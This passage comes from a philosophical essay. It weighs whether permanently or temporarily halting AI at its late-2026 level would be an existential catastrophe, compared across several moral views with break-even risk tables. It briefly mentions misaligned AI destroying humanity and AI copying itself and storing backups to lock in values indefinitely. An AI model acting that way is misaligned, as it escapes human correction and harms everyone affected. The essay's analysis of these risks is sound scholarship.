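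- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

Permanent stagnation includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, an endless cycle of collapse and recovery, and plateauing.

Because maturity depends on what is achievable, the cause of a plateau can determine whether it belongs on this list. Humanity can reach maturity without transformative AI if the laws of physics rule it out, but falls permanently short of maturity if transformative AI is possible and a ban prevents it forever. Two worlds could therefore have the same machines, incomes and lifespans, and only the one with the ban would have suffered an existential catastrophe. The classification depends on what humanity could have achieved, which may matter little to the people living in those worlds.

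Bostrom adds that an existential catastrophe in his sense need not be bad all things considered. If transformative AI would almost certainly lead to permanent tyranny, banning it could be the best choice available, even though a ban would destroy humanity's chance of reaching maturity. Calling a permanent plateau an existential catastrophe therefore doesn't settle whether to choose it.

Under his less flexible rule for action, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A permanent plateau below maturity cannot be OK. The rule would therefore favour a gamble with a 99 percent risk of extinction and a 1 percent chance of success over a billion happy years on a plateau. It also gives no reason to prefer those billion years to extinction tomorrow, since neither outcome is OK. Bostrom offers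 it only as a rule of thumb, and it works badly in this case.

A temporary plateau can satisfy the rule, because humanity may still reach maturity afterwards. Waiting is better under the rule whenever it raises the overall chance of reaching maturity.

Forethought shows that the rule is reliable only if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best, an assumption it calls Dichotomy. Bostrom supports this assumption by arguing that sufficiently good civilisations might gradually converge on the best path. In Forethought's example, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value would go on to achieve 90 percent.

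If Bostrom is right, a decent society on a plateau would probably end the plateau once that was safe. But people may never work out what the best future is, or may work it out and not care. A permanent ban could also stop them from acting on what they had learned.

### What counts as losing humanity's potential

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023) shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the definition's meaning depends heavily on how "potential" is understood.

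If humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, almost nothing destroys it, because some tiny chance of recovery nearly always remains. Greaves gives the example of a world dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. The best future would still be possible, but the dictatorship would surely count as a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, a ban on AI with only a 1 percent chance of ever ending would not damage humanity's potential.

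"Potential" could also mean how well things would go if humanity made the best possible choices. An enforced plateau would then look harmless, because humanity could choose to lift the ban. Greaves rejects this reading too, because people's failure to choose well makes many catastrophes likely. She concludes that it is most useful to read "potential" as expected value.

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They call an event that greatly increases expected value an existential eucatastrophe.

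Suppose someone will build transformative AI unless a permanent ban stops them. If the risk of catastrophe is *p* and success scores 1, expected value before the ban is 1 − *p*. Afterwards it is *v*, the value of the plateau. The ban therefore changes expected value by the factor

*v* / (1 − *p*).

| Value of the plateau | Effect of the ban if the risk is 20% | Effect of the ban if the risk is 80% |
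|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Rises by an eighth | Rises to 4.5 times its earlier level |
| 0.3 | Falls by 63% | Rises by half |
| 0.01 | Falls by 99% | Falls by 95% |

The same ban can be a catastrophe or a eucatastrophe, depending on the risk it removes. In the middle row, the answer also depends on what counts as a "large fraction". Greaves suggests that 50 or 90 percent would be reasonable. A loss of 63 percent is a catastrophe by the 50 percent standard but not by the 90 percent standard. A commenter in the forum discussion *Against Maxipok* uses a standard close to the 90 percent one, counting a permanent arrangement as an existential catastrophe if it leaves less than a tenth of the value that was otherwise possible.

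On this definition, a ban can also do most of its damage long after it begins. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and Ord, a totalitarian regime takes over the world, leaving a slight chance of escape, and later that chance disappears. They count two catastrophes, because each event destroys most of the expected value that remained. Similarly, a ban that people intend to lift after 30 years might destroy very little expected value at first, and the catastrophe would come if a later government made the ban impossible to lift.

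A technical plateau fits the definition less well, because there may be no event that caused the loss. Greaves points out that "humanity never settles space" describes something that fails to happen, so it is odd to call it a catastrophe. An event that made settlement much less likely could be one, however. She also distinguishes causing a loss from discovering it. If physicists proved that transformative AI was impossible, many people would expect less of the future, but the proof would not have made the future worse.

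The cause of a plateau matters for deciding what to prevent, since nobody can prevent a law of nature, but it doesn't affect how good life on the plateau would be. The forum post *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus on astronomical waste* recommends discussing extinction and collapse separately from plateauing and flawed realisation. Doing so would remove much confusion. Extinction and collapse are bad on many moral theories, while how bad plateauing is depends much more on the theory.

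### The argument that stagnation is as bad as extinction

*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, a forum essay from 2025, argues that never building advanced AI would be a loss comparable to extinction. It compares two futures. In one, misaligned AI destroys humanity this century, and the future has no value. In the other, people avoid advanced AI and live on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as they do now, until a supervolcano erupts or an asteroid hits. The essay suggests that the second future might realise a billionth of the value that was possible.

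Stagnation loses 99.9999998 percent of the value of a future that realises half of what was possible, and extinction loses all of it. For a totalist who accepts these numbers, the two losses are practically the same. They are very different on a person-affecting view, because only extinction kills everyone alive.

The argument relies on the premise that technology stagnates forever without advanced AI, for which the essay gives three reasons. AI could speed up scientific projects that might otherwise take millennia. Preventing pandemics, asteroid impacts and ecological collapse may require more intelligence and coordination than people can manage unaided. Settling other stars would almost certainly require autonomous intelligent machines.

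Only the last of these comes close to showing that progress would end. Even if researchers without transformative AI needed a hundred times as long to do what it could do in a century, they would take 10,000 years, a tenth of the 100,000 years assumed in the essay. Defence against asteroids has already begun. In 2022, NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

The essay also sets a low threshold for advanced AI, counting any AI agent that can plan and has strategic awareness, which is roughly an understanding of how its actions could gain it power. Some systems of late 2026 arguably meet that description, so a plateau at their level may not be a future "without advanced AI" in the essay's sense, even though it would lack transformative AI.

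Small doubts about the premise change the numbers enormously. Suppose people on a plateau have a 10 percent chance of eventually settling space and achieving most of what transformative AI could have achieved. The plateau would then have about a tenth of the value of success, which is 100 million times the essay's figure. A totalist would still consider the loss huge, but could no longer treat a plateau as almost as bad as extinction.

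There are other reasons to doubt that a plateau would be a good outcome. Humanity would need a yearly extinction risk of at most 0.001 percent to have even a 37 percent chance of lasting 100,000 years. The strictest bans might also stop much more than AI. If governments outlawed programming languages, most of modern science would become impossible, and the essay's premise would be close to true.

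In places, the essay's premise is only that AI is "plausibly" necessary for the best futures, but elsewhere the essay describes a future without advanced AI as "perpetual technological stagnation" and calls a prosperous long-term future without AI "practically infeasible". The evidence supports only the weaker claim, which is enough to make a permanent plateau a serious risk for a totalist, but not enough to show that it would be one of the worst possible outcomes.

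### If value has a ceiling

Many people find it hard to believe that a happy world could be almost worthless just because a much larger one was possible. To explore this intuition, Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science and technology advance without endangering the world, negotiation has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

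The paper accepts that a common-sense utopia has, by common-sense standards, at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. No future seems good enough to justify trading a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1 percent chance of that future and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction.

This intuition supports a plateau less than it may seem to. It implies only that the utopia has more than a thousandth of the value of the best future. To justify refusing a gamble with a 20 percent risk, the utopia would need to have more than 80 percent of that value.

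A plateau could also fall far short of the utopia, which has a hundred billion happy people. About 8 billion people are alive today, and many are poor, ill or at war. The utopia's technology also keeps advancing, while AI on a plateau does not. Some of the differences are political, so people could reduce them without better AI. But nobody knows whether plateau-level technology could support a hundred billion happy people, and the description of the utopia does not exclude transformative AI.

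The intuition is easier to defend if value has an upper limit. Forethought's example is a view on which the value of an outcome is

*V* = *f*(*W*),

where *W* is the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives and *f* rises towards a ceiling that it never exceeds. One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, *f*(*W*) = tanh(*W*/*s*). The constant *s* determines how much wellbeing it takes to get near the ceiling.

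The next table applies this function to a permanent plateau with 10¹⁶ lives, Bostrom's estimate for Earth over a billion years. It assumes that success creates enough good lives for the function's value to nearly reach its ceiling.

| *s*, in good lives | Plateau's share of the best possible value | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| 10¹⁶ | 76% | 24% |
| 10¹⁷ | 10% | 90% |
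| 10²⁰ | 0.01% | 99.99% |

Only a low ceiling helps the case for a plateau, and only if the plateau lasts. If *s* is 10¹⁵, a plateau that ended after a million years would contain 10¹³ lives and have only 1 percent of the best possible value.

Forethought's paper rejects bounded value as a defence of Dichotomy. The defence is that if a moderately good future is already near the ceiling on value, most futures in which humanity survives have nearly the same value. This works only if the ceiling is low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, yet high enough that humanity is not near it already.

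A ceiling on total value also makes present choices depend on distant facts that seem irrelevant, such as how happy ancient people were or whether aliens exist. If the universe already contains many happy aliens, anything humans add is a tiny step along the curve, which is almost straight over that distance. A person with this view should then act much like an ordinary totalist, though with more concern for losses than gains, and the plateau would lose most of the advantage it has in the table.

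Forethought finds it very implausible that the badness of suffering has a limit, because making a world of torture much bigger always seems to make it much worse. If suffering has no such limit but the value of happiness does, the worst futures are far worse than the best ones are good. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. On that assumption, Forethought calculates that humanity's survival would be bad on balance if there were more than about a one in 10²² chance that someone would fill them with suffering.

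A permanent plateau on Earth would keep much of the good and prevent suffering on a cosmic scale, but no plateau is certain to last. On a view that gives overwhelming weight to preventing such suffering, even a one in a billion chance that the plateau would end and people would settle space would outweigh everything good about it. The view would then favour extinction, which is a strong reason to doubt it.

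None of this proves that value is unlimited. Forethought argues against the claim that futures fall into two groups, and someone can reject that claim and still think a happy civilisation on Earth would have much of what matters.

Most people will be unsure which view is right, and averaging the views is difficult because it requires comparing value across them. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a bounded view on which the plateau scores 0.9 and a totalist view on which it scores almost 0. The average is about 0.45, so the break-even risk is about 55 percent. This assumes the best future is equally valuable on both views. If stubbing a toe is equally bad on both views instead, the best future is vastly more valuable on the totalist view, which then determines the result. Forethought notes that philosophers disagree about how to make such comparisons and whether they mean anything.

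### Control, work and time to think

A plateau may protect goods that calculations based on income or lifespan leave out, the most important of which is probably human control. Someone who values human control highly will rate a future lower if friendly AI makes everyone comfortable but also makes all the important decisions.

If a plateau scores 0.6 and the best transformative future scores 1, the break-even risk is 40 percent. But if half of all successful futures leave people comfortable but powerless, and those futures score only 0.5, the average score for success falls to 0.75 and the break-even risk falls to 20 percent.

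But a permanent plateau takes a choice away from later generations. Carlsmith's earlier notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, define access to AI's benefits as being in a position to get them if one wants to. By this definition, people who could use AI to end disease but decide against it still have access, while people living under a ban they can't lift do not. Concern for human control therefore supports a temporary plateau more clearly than a permanent one.

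It also matters who imposes the ban, and why. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine leaders who stop AI because it threatens their own position. Such a ban would protect people from control by machines but make it harder for them to remove their rulers.

Preserving meaningful work is a weaker reason to want a plateau. Many nurses, teachers and scientists value being needed, and transformative AI could take that away. But a plateau at the level of late 2026 would come too late for some of them, since AI already proves theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove. Many other people do exhausting or dangerous jobs only because they need the money. People also enjoy many activities in which nobody needs them, such as chess, which is still popular decades after computers surpassed the world champion.

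Time for moral reflection may be much more valuable, because transformative AI could make a society's values permanent. A Forethought paper explains that an AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself, storing backups and checking that its goals had not changed. If such technology had existed in 1800, laws permitting slavery might still be in force. The paper suggests delaying artificial general intelligence through international agreements or limits on computing power, partly to give people more time to deliberate. Forethought considers the permanent lock-in of values or institutions this century at least as likely as extinction.

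However, delay alone doesn't improve anyone's values. A dictator could consolidate power during the same years and then use AI to make it permanent. People would also lack advanced AI's help with moral thinking during a plateau, though existing systems can already explain arguments and challenge assumptions.

Forethought recommends that major treaties include clauses requiring governments to renew them. Such a clause in a ban on AI would reduce the danger that a temporary plateau became permanent by accident. It would also give opponents a regular chance to end the ban before AI was safe.

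### Poverty, disease and animal suffering

The people who would lose most from a plateau have the least to gain from preserving the present. Someone who is dying of a disease that transformative AI might cure, or who lives on less than $3 a day, has much less to protect than someone with a satisfying job, good health and a vote.

A plateau would preserve even less of value for animals. People raise and kill tens of billions of farm animals a year, many in very poor conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that 8 billion people have lives worth +1 each and 30 billion farm animals have lives worth −0.1 each. The animals' suffering then cancels three eighths of the value of the human lives. If each animal's life is worth −0.27 instead, the suffering cancels all of that value. Greaves notes that some writers already think human extinction would be good on balance because of what people do to other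 species. On such a view, a long plateau with present-day farming could be worse than extinction.

It is unclear whether transformative AI would help animals. It could make animal-free meat cheap enough to replace animal farming, or it could let people take factory farms to other planets. People could also end the worst practices during a plateau by changing laws and diets. So although animal suffering is a strong reason to want a better world than today's, it is a much weaker reason to prefer either transformative AI or a plateau.

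### Giving priority to the worst off

Bostrom argues that people who give extra weight to the worst off should favour launching superintelligence earlier. But that extra weight also makes a catastrophe that killed everyone count for more, because having their lives cut short would make almost all of its victims very badly off.

A simple example shows how these effects compare. On a plateau, half the population has a wellbeing of 1 and the other half has 16. In a catastrophe, everyone has 0. The right-hand column gives priority to the worst off by adding up the square roots of people's wellbeing, so raising someone from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising someone from 9 to 16.

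| Result of success | Break-even risk if all wellbeing counts equally | Break-even risk with priority to the worst off |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has 16 | 47% | 38% |
| The poor rise from 1 to 4, the rich stay at 16 | 15% | 17% |
| The rich rise from 16 to 64, the poor stay at 1 | 74% | 44% |

Giving priority to the worst off raises the acceptable risk in only one of the three cases, and only slightly: when all the gains go to the poor but leave them poorer than the rich. It lowers the acceptable risk even when success brings everyone up to the same level. It lowers it most when the gains go to people who are already rich, because those gains then count for much less. So Bostrom's argument needs more than the assumption that the worst off would benefit.

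### Verdicts on four moral views

The next table compares temporary and permanent plateaus with the transformative path and with today's world continuing unchanged. The assumptions are that AI plateaus at about its late-2026 level, that people can keep the risk of misuse fairly low, and that success on the transformative path would bring much longer lives and much greater wealth.

| Moral view | Plateau | Compared with today's world | Compared with the transformative path |
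|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | Temporary | Better, because people benefit from existing AI and may live to see safer AI | Better if research makes AI safer quickly, worse if most people now alive die waiting |
| Person-affecting | Permanent | Better, through modest gains in health and income | Worse, unless catastrophe is very likely or researchers can cure ageing without transformative AI |
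| Totalist | Temporary | Far better, because a vast future remains possible | Better if it raises the overall chance of reaching that future |
| Totalist | Permanent | Somewhat better if it makes humanity safer | Much worse, unless success is extremely unlikely or would add few good lives |
| Bounded value | Temporary | Better | Better if AI becomes safer faster than the dangers of waiting add up |
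| Bounded value | Permanent | Better if people live well and civilisation lasts | Better if the risk of catastrophe is larger than the share of value that the plateau gives up |
| Priority to the worst off | Temporary | Better if cheap AI and medicine reach poor people | Better if it makes AI safer or its gains more widely shared, worse if many of the poor and sick die waiting |
| Priority to the worst off | Permanent | Better if the benefits of existing AI reach poor people | Worse if the gains would reach the worst off at low risk, better if they would share only the danger |
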